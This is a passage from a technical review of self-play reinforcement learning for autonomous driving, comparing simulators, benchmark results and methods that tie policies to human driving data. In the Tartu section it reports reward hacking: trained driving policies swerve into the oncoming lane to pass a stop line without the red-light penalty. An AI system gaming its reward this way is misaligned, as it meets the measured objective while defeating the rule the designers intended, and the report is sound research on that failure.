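where v is the vehicle's speed in m/s and α is a random number between 0 and 3. Reaching a goal earns 1. At 10 m/s, a driver with α = 0 loses 1 in a collision, which one goal would repay. A driver with α = 3 loses 4 and has good reason to hold back. In the same way, a driver with a low penalty for red lights is likely to run them, and a few drivers care so little about lane direction that they will drive against the traffic.

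The policy controlling each vehicle is given that vehicle's weights but not those of the others. It therefore can't distinguish a cautious approaching driver from a reckless one, and has to choose actions that are reasonably safe with either.

Vehicle size varies too, from 0.8 to 7 metres in length. The smallest boxes represent pedestrians and the largest represent trucks, but all of them move according to the bicycle model. After training, the developers can choose a size and driving style without retraining. To see which weights mattered most, they ran the policy on nuPlan scenes with 200 random combinations of weights. The preferred side of the lane explained the most variation in the vehicle's path, followed by how closely the vehicle had to approach its goal.

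This makes the policy more robust to different drivers, but all the variety comes from terms the designers put in the reward. Varying the weights cannot by itself produce a human habit that has no corresponding term, such as flashing the headlights to let someone go first.

### Filtering out uneventful driving

Most simulated driving is uneventful. When a car follows an empty lane, the critic predicts the outcome almost perfectly, so the advantage of the chosen action is close to zero. PPO learns almost nothing from such a step, but processing it takes as much computation as processing a near miss.

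Gigaflow discards steps with advantages close to zero. It keeps a running average of the largest absolute advantage and drops every step whose absolute advantage is less than 1% of that average. If the average is 5, for example, it drops steps with advantages between −0.05 and 0.05. This removes about 80% of all steps, and over 90% early in training.

The filter raised training speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps per second and also improved the driving. In tests with about 30% of the full computing budget, a policy trained without the filter failed to reach up to 5% of its destinations in time. Filtering likely helps because rare events make up a larger share of the remaining data.

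These speeds affect the comparison of simulators in the first section. Wu and colleagues' figure of 530,000 steps per second for Gigaflow matches its speed without the filter. With the filter, Gigaflow runs one billion steps in about 14 minutes instead of 31, and TerraZero's speed advantage on eight GPUs falls from about five times to just over two.

### 9,500 years of driving in ten days

Gigaflow ran 38,400 worlds at once on a single machine with eight GPUs.

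| Measure | Per hour | Full training run |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 4.4 billion | 1 trillion |
| Distance | 7.2 million km | 1.6 billion km |
| Driving time | 42 years | 9,500 years |

The full run took just under ten days and cost under $8,000, at the developers' estimate of less than $5 per million kilometres. The years of driving are summed over all the vehicles, which averaged about 19 km/h, so this was slow city driving with a lot of waiting.

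To measure the effect of longer training, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used a test in which an obstruction forces several highway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps, the vehicles left their lanes and crashed. After 1 billion, only those on the right got through. At 5 billion, vehicles began to merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually failed until much later. Vehicles in every lane succeeded reliably only after 100 billion steps. CARLA's original reinforcement learning experiments stopped at 10 million.

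### Results on the public benchmarks

All the benchmark tests involve zero-shot transfer, in which a policy drives in a new setting without further training. The table shows what controlled the other road users in each test, including a long test inside Gigaflow.

| Test | Other road users | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Rule-based vehicles and scripted events | Best score among the drivers compared |
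| nuPlan val14 | IDM vehicles, replayed pedestrians | 93.8 out of 100; 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes |
| Waymax | IDM vehicles on recorded paths | 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes |
| WOSAC | Copies of the policy, scripted pedestrians | Realism of 0.62 |
| Long test in Gigaflow | Copies of the policy | One incident per 3 million km |

The nuPlan, Waymax and WOSAC tests don't show how the policy copes with a human driver's decisions about when to brake or give way, so the developers' description of the recorded scenes as driving "amidst human drivers" is misleading. In nuPlan, the other cars start where real ones did, but IDM then controls them, and only the pedestrians keep following recorded human movements. In Waymax, the other cars follow the paths of real drivers, but IDM sets their speed. WOSAC compares the simulated traffic with a recording afterwards, so no recorded human shares the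 road with the policy.

The nuPlan test, Val14, is a public set of scenes from 14 common situations. The Gigaflow policy never trained on nuPlan's roads but scored higher than PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that had done well on the test. The developers examined all 15 of the policy's collisions and attributed none to the policy. Nine came from invalid starting positions or sensor noise, four from replayed pedestrians who walked into the vehicle, and two from other vehicles that ran red lights.

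On Waymax, Gigaflow's developers judged only five of the 187 collisions to be avoidable and the policy's fault, or about one per 8,800 scenes. Counting all 187, the collision rate was 0.42%, far below the 4.91% that Fu and colleagues reported in IDM traffic for their policy trained among replayed cars. The comparison is approximate because Gigaflow's developers had first repaired some faults in Waymax's IDM cars.

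The CARLA result is a weaker test of driving on new roads, because the training maps were altered versions of CARLA towns. But it tests longer drives, since CARLA routes are 1 to 3 km long and take several minutes, while the recorded scenes last 8 to 14 seconds. One policy did well on both CARLA and nuPlan, even though CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting a vehicle, whereas the nuPlan score ignores red lights and rewards progress.

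### How realistic the traffic is

In Wu and colleagues' comparison, recorded human behaviour scores 0.722 for realism, and traffic in which nobody moves scores 0.501. Gigaflow's score of 0.62 is slightly more than halfway from motionless traffic to the human reference.

Part of its score also has little to do with driving. Adding small random errors to every position, to imitate the noise in Waymo's recordings, improved the result by two points. Gigaflow's developers also point out that a perfect score for collisions would require simulated vehicles to crash wherever the recorded ones did, and they had trained their policy to avoid crashes.

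### 17.5 simulated years between incidents

For the long test, the developers removed the random disturbances, restored CARLA's normal traffic lights and put 50 vehicles in each world. They gave every vehicle cautious reward weights and let it choose an action 15 times a second. They also made other vehicles look 10 cm larger on each side to leave a safety margin. The vehicles averaged 17.5 years of driving, or just over 3 million km, before colliding or leaving the road.

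Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with human driving in the United States, where police record one crash per 829,000 km. A San Francisco study that counted more minor crashes found one every 24,800 km. Taken literally, these figures make the policy between 3.6 and 120 times safer than human drivers. But every other driver in the test was an equally cautious copy of the policy, and nobody drove drunk or misjudged a distance. The vehicles also received nearly perfect information and drove on versions of the maps they had trained on. The result measures how reliable the simulated traffic is, which matters if researchers want to use that traffic to test something else, but it is weak evidence of how often the policy would crash among people.

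Reaching such a low rate also required extensive work on the simulator. Once the policy drove well, rare programming errors caused most of the remaining incidents. Some vehicles appeared to leave the road because the map files had gaps less than a millimetre wide between lanes. The developers watched videos of the failures, fixed the faults and trained again. This is a sensible way to build a simulator, but it means the incident rate reflects fixes to the simulator as well as better driving.

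### TerraZero adds real roads and scripted hazards

Applied Intuition presented TerraZero in July 2026. Wu and colleagues criticise Gigaflow for using altered copies of a few invented maps and a single bicycle model for every kind of road user. They also object that it has no construction zones, crash sites or jaywalkers.

Their driving policy trains on the road layouts of nuPlan's four cities but uses none of the recorded journeys. Vehicles start at random places with random goals. Scripts add hazards such as lanes closed by traffic cones, clusters of crashed cars and pedestrians crossing mid-block. Some scripted cars follow IDM with a default, assertive or cautious style that can change during an episode, and others use a planner similar to PDM-Closed. About 30% of the learning vehicles are not given their goal and have to follow the road sensibly.

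TerraZero also concentrates on eventful driving, but it does this by sampling instead of a fixed cut-off. It chooses a stretch of driving i with probability

pᵢ ∝ (Σ |A|)^α

where the sum covers the advantages in that stretch and α here controls how strongly the sampling favours large ones. A near miss can therefore appear in several updates while a quiet stretch appears in none. To stop this from distorting the average, each stretch has a weight of (N pᵢ)^−β, where N is the number of stretches. If β is 1, a stretch that comes up three times as often as average counts for a third as much each time.

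### Scores on common and rare situations

On val14, TerraZero scored 94.19 against Gigaflow's 93.8. The table gives the main parts of the score, with higher numbers better throughout.

| Part of the score | TerraZero | Gigaflow | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 94.19 | 93.8 | 92.13 |
| No at-fault collision | 99.02 | 98.4 | 97.90 |
| Time to collision | 95.62 | 93.8 | 93.83 |
| Comfort | 97.94 | 96.4 | 94.72 |
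| Progress along the route | 92.91 | 93.6 | 90.26 |

The overall difference of 0.39 points is too small to show that TerraZero is the better driver. The gap in collisions is equivalent to about seven of the 1,118 scenes, and Gigaflow's developers attributed all of Gigaflow's collisions to the benchmark or other road users. Unlike Gigaflow, TerraZero had also trained on the road layouts of the test cities.

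Reward conditioning also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues used the same trained network for both of their planning benchmarks but chose different reward and vehicle settings for each. This is legitimate, since a real operator would also select a driving style. But if developers choose the settings by trying several on the test scenes, the score will be somewhat higher than it would be on new scenes.

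The difference was much larger on InterPlan, the set of nuPlan scenes altered to contain rare events. TerraZero scored 70.87 on the standard 80 scenes. The best earlier planner in Wu and colleagues' comparison was SPDM, a rule-based extension of PDM-Closed, which scored 63.66 when it considered 60 possible paths at each step. With 15 paths, SPDM scored only 42.00 on InterPlan, although its val14 score was higher (92.28 instead of 91.60). The planner from the first section that combines rules with a language model scored 74 on InterPlan, but Wu and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

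Each of the 80 scenes is worth at most 1.25 points, so TerraZero's lead over SPDM equals about six scenes going from complete failure to a perfect score. The lead is somewhat more credible because TerraZero also did well on a larger set of 335 scenes, where it scored 71.31 compared with 61.82 for the next-best planner with a result on that set. Most of its lost points came from slow progress rather than collisions. Its progress score was 67.1, while it avoided at-fault collisions at a rate of 95.5%.

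These scenes are rare in recorded traffic but not in TerraZero's training, where scripts produce construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalkers, all among InterPlan's main categories. The result is good evidence that practising known hazards works, but weaker evidence about hazards that neither the benchmark's designers nor Applied Intuition thought of.

TerraZero's simulated traffic was also slightly more realistic than Gigaflow's, scoring 0.632 against 0.619. In a newer version of the test, TerraZero scored 0.740, compared with 0.766 for a model trained on human recordings. Despite these similar scores, the two models drove quite differently. The test generates 32 possible futures for each scene, and TerraZero's closest one was 6.07 metres from the recorded paths on average, compared with 1.47 metres for the other model. But only 0.6% of TerraZero's simulated vehicles collided, compared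 with 6% for the model trained on recordings. TerraZero appears to drive safely along paths that people would often not have taken, though some of the distance may come from its vehicles heading for different destinations.

### A transfer matrix across datasets and cities

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a policy drives best on the kind of roads it trained on. They trained five policies, one each on maps from Waymo, CARLA, all of nuPlan, nuPlan's US cities, and Las Vegas alone. They tested every policy on Waymo scenes and in each of the four nuPlan cities. The results form a transfer matrix, with one row per training source and one column per test area.

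They filled in two such grids, one with the realism score for vehicles and the other with a safety score from the newer version of NAVSIM. The second grid uses log replay for everyone except the policy's car. The safety score is the lowest of four measures (at-fault collisions, staying on the road, direction of travel and time to collision), so good results on some measures cannot make up for a serious failure on another.

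| Score | Range of averages across training sources | Range of averages across test areas |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | 0.720 to 0.731 | 0.684 to 0.760 |
| Safety | 0.722 to 0.740 | 0.544 to about 0.83 |

The test area affected the results far more than the training source did. Las Vegas was the hardest area for safety, even for the policy trained only there. The policy trained on five CARLA towns came last on both measures, but by less than 0.02, even though the Waymo policy had maps from nearly half a million scenes.

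Each cell is based on about 100 scenes. If the safety score were a pass rate of about 73%, a cell would have a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. An average over five cells would have a standard error of 2 points, so the test could not reliably detect a 5-point difference between two training sources. The uncertainty in that comparison would be smaller if every policy drove the same scenes. The score in Las Vegas is too low to be due to chance, but policies could have a modest advantage on familiar roads even though the training sources scored similarly. The realism scores on Waymo scenes are weak evidence of such an advantage, since the Waymo policy scored 0.745 and the nuPlan policy 0.713.

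Differences in results between the test areas may not reflect driving difficulty. Wu and colleagues found errors in the converted road edges for Boston and Pittsburgh, where the off-road measure flagged even recorded human-driven cars several times as often as elsewhere. These errors may help explain Boston's low realism, although Pittsburgh had the highest average realism.

In Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, the policy trained on US cities scored 0.747 for realism, almost the same as the 0.748 of the policy whose training included Singapore. The US-trained policy evidently follows the direction of the lane instead of always keeping right. However, the policy gets lane directions from the map, and working them out from road markings and other cars would be harder.

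Wu and colleagues attribute the even results to domain randomization. This is plausible, but the matrix can't confirm it because all five policies were trained with randomization. Testing a sixth policy trained without it would have shown whether that policy performed worse outside its training environment.

### OpenGigaflow

Gigaflow's results were hard for outsiders to build on without an open version of the same quality. In 2026, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues from the car-parts supplier Valeo, the research lab KE:SAI and New York University released one. *Announcing OpenGigaflow* provides the simulator, the training code and trained policies. Like Gigaflow's, these policies learned entirely on CARLA maps without human driving data.

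The team reports that the policies match the benchmark performance of Gigaflow and TerraZero, which would mean a score of around 94 on val14. It also claims to match DriveZero, a related system with a reported average of 93.57 across three sets of nuPlan scenes (Wang, 2026). The team describes its results as close to the best available, so small shortfalls on individual benchmarks would be consistent with the claim.

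OpenGigaflow reproduces the original training recipe on one GPU instead of eight. With eight recent workstation GPUs, it runs 10.5 million agent-steps per second, 3.75 times the rate Wu and colleagues report for TerraZero on eight server GPUs, though some of that difference may come from newer hardware. At this speed, Gigaflow's trillion steps would take about 26 hours. A university group can therefore repeat an experiment that once took a large machine ten days, and rerun it with one part of the recipe changed at a time to see which parts matter.

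### What agreement among the three systems establishes

Three teams wrote separate simulators and obtained policies that perform about equally well in nuPlan's traffic, so Gigaflow's scores are unlikely to be a fluke or the result of a programming error. Two of the systems never trained on a real road layout. None needed recorded human driving to score well, which many researchers would not have expected when rule-based planners still led these benchmarks.

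The three results are not fully independent, however. TerraZero takes its reward terms and network style from Gigaflow, and OpenGigaflow is a reproduction of Gigaflow. Eugene Vinitsky of New York University worked on both Gigaflow and OpenGigaflow. All three systems also give their policies clean lists of objects. A weakness in this shared design could appear in all three. Another reproduction, in Tartu, was weaker, so the method does not always work equally well.

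Shared benchmarks are a bigger limitation, because they can miss a weakness that all three policies share. Suppose each policy learned to pull out in front of approaching cars because the copies it trained with always braked in time. IDM cars in nuPlan also brake for a vehicle directly ahead, so the habit might barely lower the policy's score, but it would be dangerous around human drivers who are distracted or unwilling to yield. A fourth policy with the same score would not make this kind of failure less likely.

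Developers can also run the val14 scenes repeatedly while choosing settings and fixing faults in their policies. Gigaflow's developers used val14 because nuPlan's official evaluation servers were no longer available. KE:SAI argues for testing on examples that developers never see, and its challenge with AlpaSim does this for camera-based policies. At scores near 94, many of the remaining failures come from faulty scenes, so a higher val14 score may mean only that a policy has adapted to those scenes' faults.

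A real vehicle would also test control and perception, which nuPlan simplifies. Its simulated car obeys the bicycle model, and a standard controller drives it along the policy's planned path. The off-road tests in the previous section suggest that a good tracking controller could make up for this simplification, but they did not involve traffic. nuPlan's object data has some errors, such as missing traffic lights and obstacles that appear late, but it is unusually clean and no substitute for a car's own perception. TerraZero can add noise to its observations, but this option is off by default.

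The developers acknowledge most of this. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that nobody can claim self-play works in the physical world until someone has transferred a policy trained that way to it. Wu and colleagues leave real-world transfer experiments to future work and note that randomization does not fully solve the problem of tyre friction and suspension. KE:SAI now has a research vehicle and plans to use it to study sensor noise and calibration.

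## Traffic rules and human conventions in self-play drivers

The weaker reproduction in Tartu is useful because its developers published its failures in detail. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu in Estonia trained self-play policies on a map of the city, where they hope to run them on a real car. The policies scored about 30 out of 100 on CARLA's standard test routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. They lost some points because the simulator's rules differ from the benchmark's, and others because of behavior that would be dangerous around human drivers.

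### Training on a map of Tartu

Sisask and colleagues built their training environment in PufferDrive, an open-source object-level simulator, and copied much of Gigaflow's method, including its random reward weights. The map has 436 km of drivable lanes, from residential streets where drivers give way to the right to junctions with up to 16 incoming lanes. Each training episode takes place in a 200-by-200-metre area with 32 vehicles, up to 48 more parked at the roadside, and pedestrians who follow fixed paths.

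They trained two networks of about 600,000 parameters each, a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's. The first, Deep Sets, condenses each group of objects into one summary and has a short-term memory. The second, a Transformer, compares all the objects with one another but uses only information from the current moment. Each trained for eight to ten days on one GPU. In that time, Deep Sets collected 630 years of simulated driving and the slower Transformer collected 57, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow's policy. Because the setup differed from Gigaflow's in so many ways, the study cannot show which difference lowered the scores most.

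### Hidden variation in steering and acceleration

In every episode, the Tartu simulator multiplies each vehicle's steering and acceleration commands by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1, so if the policy asks for 10° of steering, the wheels may turn by anything from 9° to 11°. Gigaflow varies its vehicles in a similar way but gives the policy the values, while the Tartu simulator hides them. It also hides the road's grip, which the researchers added because early policies took bends at impossible speeds.

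Without the hidden factors, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. If the car always responds exactly as commanded during training, a policy can learn a fixed command for each bend, and a small constant error then carries the car off course. When the error is hidden from the policy, it has to keep correcting the car's course based on its position. CARLA passes each command through a game engine's physics, so developers have no single factor to measure and give the policy, and the same is true of a real car. Sisask and colleagues give no scores for the version without hidden factors, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

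### Scores on CARLA routes

CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of a route that the car completes by a factor that falls with every infraction.

| Set of routes | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

On the first set, the Transformer completed 84% of the average route and Deep Sets only 56%, yet their scores were almost equal because the Transformer committed more infractions, few of which were crashes. Across all three sets, the Transformer hit or was hit by 15 vehicles and one pedestrian. Sisask and colleagues describe this record as broadly similar to Gigaflow's. The Transformer was not at fault in at least five of the 15 vehicle collisions. Other cars ran into it from behind three times, one drove into it head-on, and one run began with the cars already touching. Of the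 other ten, five were side-swipes, three happened while it was overtaking in the oncoming lane, and two followed a failure to give way at a four-way stop.

The policies also left the planned route in 45% of runs, often because they turned off in another direction when stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint. In 17% of runs they got stuck. Some stopped halfway round a tight bend that they had room to complete, probably because, unlike Gigaflow, they had never trained on CARLA's roads. Others pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, and both cars braked and never moved again.

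### Red lights and stop signs

Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations by the Transformer. In about 84% of them, the light changed after the car had crossed the stop line. The Tartu simulator penalises a car whose outline touches the line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that has passed the line but not yet fully entered the junction. These violations lower the score but don't show that the policy ignores red lights.

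The other 16% were reward hacking. The simulator draws each stop line across the incoming lane only, so the policy steered into the oncoming lane, passed the end of the line and drove through the junction without a red-light penalty. At the settings used in the tests, the penalty is 1 for crossing a stop line on red and about 0.025 per tenth of a second for driving against the direction of a lane. A two-second detour therefore adds a penalty of about 0.5, half that of running the light, and it also avoids the wait.

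The researchers propose an additional penalty for driving through a junction on a red light, whichever lane the car is in. They believe Gigaflow modelled traffic lights much as they did, but its policy ran very few red lights, and they cannot explain the difference.

The stop-sign violations were similarly mixed. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are much more common in the city, so the designers chose not to penalise a car for driving over the line. In 62% of the 117 violations, there was nobody to give way to. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14%, or about 16 cases, were dangerous. Nobody was at risk in the first group, but those violations still reflect a fault in the map and reward, because a policy that treats every stop sign as a give-way sign would break the law on a real road.

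Tests in Waymax also showed problems with basic control. Among IDM cars, the Transformer collided in 2.20% of scenes and Deep Sets in 4.32%, compared with about 0.4% for Gigaflow. Of 56 failures the researchers examined, 32% involved hitting the edge of the road, sometimes with the rear of the car as it turned away. The benchmark caused another 20% by making a vehicle appear in front of the car or inside it.

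### Who gives way in Tartu

Benchmarks cover few of the rules that matter in a particular city, so Sisask and colleagues also built their own tests on the Tartu map. In the first test, the Transformer had to turn at a junction but started in the wrong lane. It turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 cases, though it changed lanes only one to three seconds before left turns.

The next test put one car on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line, timed to reach the junction at the same moment. The policy drove both. There were no collisions in 63 cases, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Tossing a coin for each case would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five, so the result is no evidence that the policy prefers either road. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one case. Which car went first evidently depended on something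 else, such as speed or distance, and the cars avoided colliding because both used the same method.

At crosswalks, the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of 64 cases. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it drove behind them in 71% of cases, stopped in 14% and cut across in front in 15%. Sisask and colleagues count the first two outcomes, 85% in total, as giving way. A pedestrian might not count driving behind them as giving way, since a car that passes close behind at speed is frightening and leaves them no room to change their mind. Simulated pedestrians never hesitate or turn back, so training gave the policy no incentive to allow for this. The reward also has no term for letting someone cross.

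### Perfect perception in training

The Tartu policies receive the exact position, size and speed of the 63 nearest objects within 100 metres, including any hidden behind a building. A careful driver slows down at a blind corner because something may be behind it, but a policy that always knows what is there has no reason to learn this. Sisask and colleagues consider it realistic to assume a perfect map for one city but not perfect detection, and they conclude that the policy must train with hidden objects and detection errors before it can drive in Tartu. Adding noise to the finished policy's inputs would reveal the weakness but not fix it, because the policy learns caution during training, from the consequences of failing to detect something.

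### How copies settle on their own conventions

The junction test shows a general problem with self-play. Suppose two cars reach a junction at the same time and receive the illustrative rewards below, with the main-road car's reward listed first.

| | Side-road car waits | Side-road car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Main-road car goes | 1, 0.9 | −1, −1 |
| Main-road car waits | 0.9, 1 | 0.8, 0.8 |

If the main-road car always goes first, the side-road car does best to wait, and if the main-road car always waits, the side-road car does best to go. Both conventions are stable, and copies of one policy can earn equally high rewards under either. But if a policy that has learned to give the side road priority is on the side road and a person is on the main road, both go and they crash. If they swap positions, both wait. Self-play doesn't penalise the wrong convention because every car in training follows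 the same one.

*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) gives further examples. Self-play alone gives cars no reason to prefer one side of the road. Cars that can predict how their copies will react may also drive much closer together than human reaction times allow. Some conventions are hard to turn into a reward term. For example, the Tartu researchers have yet to find a general rule for deciding whether a car gave way at a stop line.

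Longer training does not necessarily help. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained policies for up to 100 billion steps and tested them in 1,000 Waymo scenes chosen for their difficult interactions. A policy trained with a simple reward for reaching the goal safely caused almost no collisions among copies of itself, but its collision rate among IDM cars was about ten times as high and did not fall steadily with training. Adding reward terms for comfort and lane position widened the gap. These policies lacked Gigaflow's varied driving styles, which Distelzweig and colleagues consider an effective but resource-intensive remedy.

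Collision rates were highest with replayed human drivers. The policy's overall score fell from 59 among copies of itself to 37 among replayed human drivers. Part of that drop reflects harder traffic, since the score of the rule-based planner PDM-Closed also fell, from 29 to 21.

Self-play policies can also remain too cautious. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most remaining failures of a well-trained self-play policy are timeouts, in which the car keeps giving way or stays in a deadlock. The method returns to an earlier moment in a failed run and tries again with five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. It keeps a successful attempt only if no other vehicle has a new or earlier accident as a result, and then trains the normal style to imitate it. One billion extra training steps, 1% of the original number, improved scores in all eight kinds of traffic in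 Distelzweig and colleagues' benchmark. The method might free the two Tartu cars that stopped nose to nose, but it rewards whatever gets the car through, so it doesn't teach the car who has priority.

### Tying self-play to human driving

Another remedy is to let the policy learn by self-play but penalise it for straying too far from human behaviour. Cornelisse and Vinitsky introduced this for driving in 2024 as Human-Regularized PPO (HR-PPO). They fitted a small network to 30 minutes of human driving from Waymo's recordings and used it as a reference. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

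D(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a) log(τ(a) / π(a))

where τ(a) is the reference's probability of action a, π(a) is the policy's, and the sum covers all actions. Suppose the reference brakes at a junction 90% of the time and drives on 10% of the time. A policy that does each half the time has a divergence of 0.37. One that brakes only 10% of the time has a divergence of 1.76, so it needs a much better reason in terms of reward.

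The simulator ran only 2,000 steps per second, which limited training to 200 scenes. In 10,000 new scenes, ordinary self-play policies collided in 8.9% of cases when driving among copies of themselves and 27.3% when driving among replayed human drivers. HR-PPO's rates were 6.4% and 14.7%, so the penalty reduced the mismatch considerably but did not remove it. About 35% of the HR-PPO failures reviewed came from not anticipating what the recorded drivers would do, and a similar share came from faults in the data or the setting.

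Policies trained directly against replayed drivers, with the same penalty, collided with them less often (11.4%) but also reached their goals less often. A policy can learn to avoid recorded cars without learning human conventions, so a low collision rate in this test is only indirect evidence that it has learned those conventions.

### Thirty minutes of human driving and 63 years of self-play

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the idea at a much larger scale. Their method has two stages:

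1. They take 200 nine-second recordings of a Waymo car with an expert human at the wheel, 30 minutes in total. They work out the driver's action at every tenth of a second and train a network to predict it. This network, the anchor, then stays fixed.
2. They train a new policy from scratch by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. It earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 1 for a collision or leaving the road. Training minimises

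L = L_PPO + λ E[D(τ ‖ π)]

where L_PPO is the ordinary PPO loss, E is the average over situations that the policy gets into, and λ is 0.075. The anchor therefore gives guidance in situations that no recording contains. It is a poor driver, and completes only 37% of scenes without a failure when it drives among replayed cars. The finished policy completes 97%, because self-play corrects the anchor's mistakes. Training takes 15 hours on one consumer GPU.

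Cornelisse and colleagues compared their policies with policies trained by the same self-play without an anchor, and with SMART, a model that learns from recordings to predict traffic. The table shows results in 10,000 new scenes. The last three columns come from tests among replayed human drivers.

| Policy | Human driving used | Collisions among copies | Collisions it caused | Left the road | Completed without failure |
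|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| SMART | 52 days | 6.1% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data reduced the number of collisions the policy caused by two-thirds, and more data helped little. But the policy left the road more than twice as often, so the share of scenes completed without any failure did not change. SMART's low completion rate is not a fair comparison because SMART predicts movement from the scene so far, without being given the destination.

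The policy's driving style changed more than its success rate. It took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene instead of 3.8, kept larger gaps and stopped cutting in. Its average distance from the human driver's position along the road fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres. The policy trained by self-play alone had evidently learned to rush, because PPO gives later rewards less weight.

The remaining collisions also appear to be milder. Cornelisse and colleagues report that 2.0% of them changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 23.3% for self-play alone. However, their figures for self-play alone are inconsistent. They report an average speed change of 2.10 m/s, but the shares of collisions they report above 1, 5 and 15 mph imply at least 2.6 m/s.

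The benefit depends on the surrounding traffic. In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the 30-minute anchor reduced the rate of collisions caused by the policy from 4.9% to 2.6% among replayed drivers, about the same as SMART's 2.7%. Among IDM cars, the rate fell only from 3.8% to 2.8%, and the share of scenes completed without failure stayed at 89%. IDM cars are not human, so the smaller improvement does not count against the method, but it suggests that the policy became better suited to recorded drivers rather than to unfamiliar drivers in general.

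The 30-minute figure also excludes some of the human data. Each training scene takes its starting positions and goals from a Waymo recording, and the main policies used 50,000 of these scenes. With only ten scenes, even the policy with an anchor caused collisions in 14% of tests, so the variety of scenes mattered far more than the anchor. The study does not compare its policies with a Gigaflow-style policy that uses designed rewards and varied driving styles, so it cannot show that human data works better than those techniques.

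Neither this experiment nor the earlier one on HR-PPO had human participants. Replayed drivers do not react to the policy, so the tests measure whether it anticipates people but not whether it can negotiate with them. Cornelisse and colleagues call transfer to the road an open question. The 2024 paper suggested testing the policies alongside people in virtual reality, which would be a safe way to repeat the Tartu junction test with a human in one of the cars.

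### SPACeR and TerraZero's reply

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stronger reference, a traffic model trained on a large collection of Waymo recordings. The reference receives the whole scene as input, while the policy receives only what is near its own vehicle. The policy's objective again includes a KL penalty, but with the two distributions exchanged. This version, D(π ‖ τ), mainly penalises actions that people hardly ever take, whereas HR-PPO's mainly penalises a policy for neglecting actions that people often take. SPACeR also has an optional reward, log τ(a), for choosing actions that are likely under the reference.

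The KL penalty raised realism on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge from 0.70 to 0.73, while the optional reward alone lowered it to 0.69. The quality of the reference mattered surprisingly little. A reference that scored only 0.64 still produced a policy that scored 0.73, which fits Cornelisse and colleagues' finding that a poor reference is good enough. The resulting policy has about 65,000 parameters and runs nearly ten times as fast as SMART, so it is practical for simulating traffic when testing other policies.

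Wu and colleagues object that HR-PPO ties behaviour to what the recordings contain, and that SPACeR needs a separate reference model. Their TerraZero policies use neither. The table compares the methods on the 2024 version of the challenge. The distance is from the recorded path to the closest of 32 simulated ones.

| Method | Human reference | Vehicle realism | Distance | Vehicles that collided | Realism of pedestrians and cyclists |
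|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 0.710 | 12.7 m | 3.8% | 0.648 |
| HR-PPO | Small imitation network | 0.716 | 12.3 m | 4.4% | 0.668 |
| SPACeR | Large traffic model | 0.741 | 4.1 m | 3.6% | 0.729 |
| TerraZero | None | 0.740 | 6.1 m | 0.6% | 0.688 |

For vehicles, TerraZero matches SPACeR's realism without any human demonstrations, using designed rewards, varied traffic and more computing power (32 GPUs, compared with one for SPACeR). For pedestrians and cyclists, SPACeR's human reference still gives it a clear advantage, perhaps because it is harder to design a reward for how people walk. Both teams worked at Applied Intuition, and the two papers share three authors.

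The realism score compares speeds, distances and road positions with a recording, so it does not settle the argument about conventions. Chang and colleagues describe a simulated driver that scored low for map behaviour because it legally continued straight on where the recorded driver turned into a car park. A policy could also score well overall and still give way to the wrong car at a quiet junction, because such moments make up a small part of the data. Neither team has published a test like the one in Tartu, where the rule is known and an observer records who goes first.

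Human data from one place may also teach the wrong rules for another. Waymo's recordings come from American cities and would contain little about giving way to the right on an Estonian residential street. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) adapts a policy to a new city by self-play on its map, without recordings of local drivers. A map can supply the lanes and junctions, but it may not be enough to teach a policy the rules. The Tartu policy had the city's stop lines in its input and ignored them. If 30 minutes of demonstrations is really enough for an anchor, recording a local driver would be an easy first step.

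## From abstract simulators to camera images

The self-play policies in the last two sections drive from lists of objects, but a car's cameras supply images. One option is to run detection software on the images and pass the resulting boxes to the policy. Two systems from 2026 instead use a self-play policy to teach a network to turn images into driving decisions. Rowe and colleagues built Gigapixel, the cuboid simulator from the first section, for this purpose. *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a TerraZero policy. Both teams assume that the self-play policy already drives well, so only its perception has to change.

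### Learning from a privileged teacher

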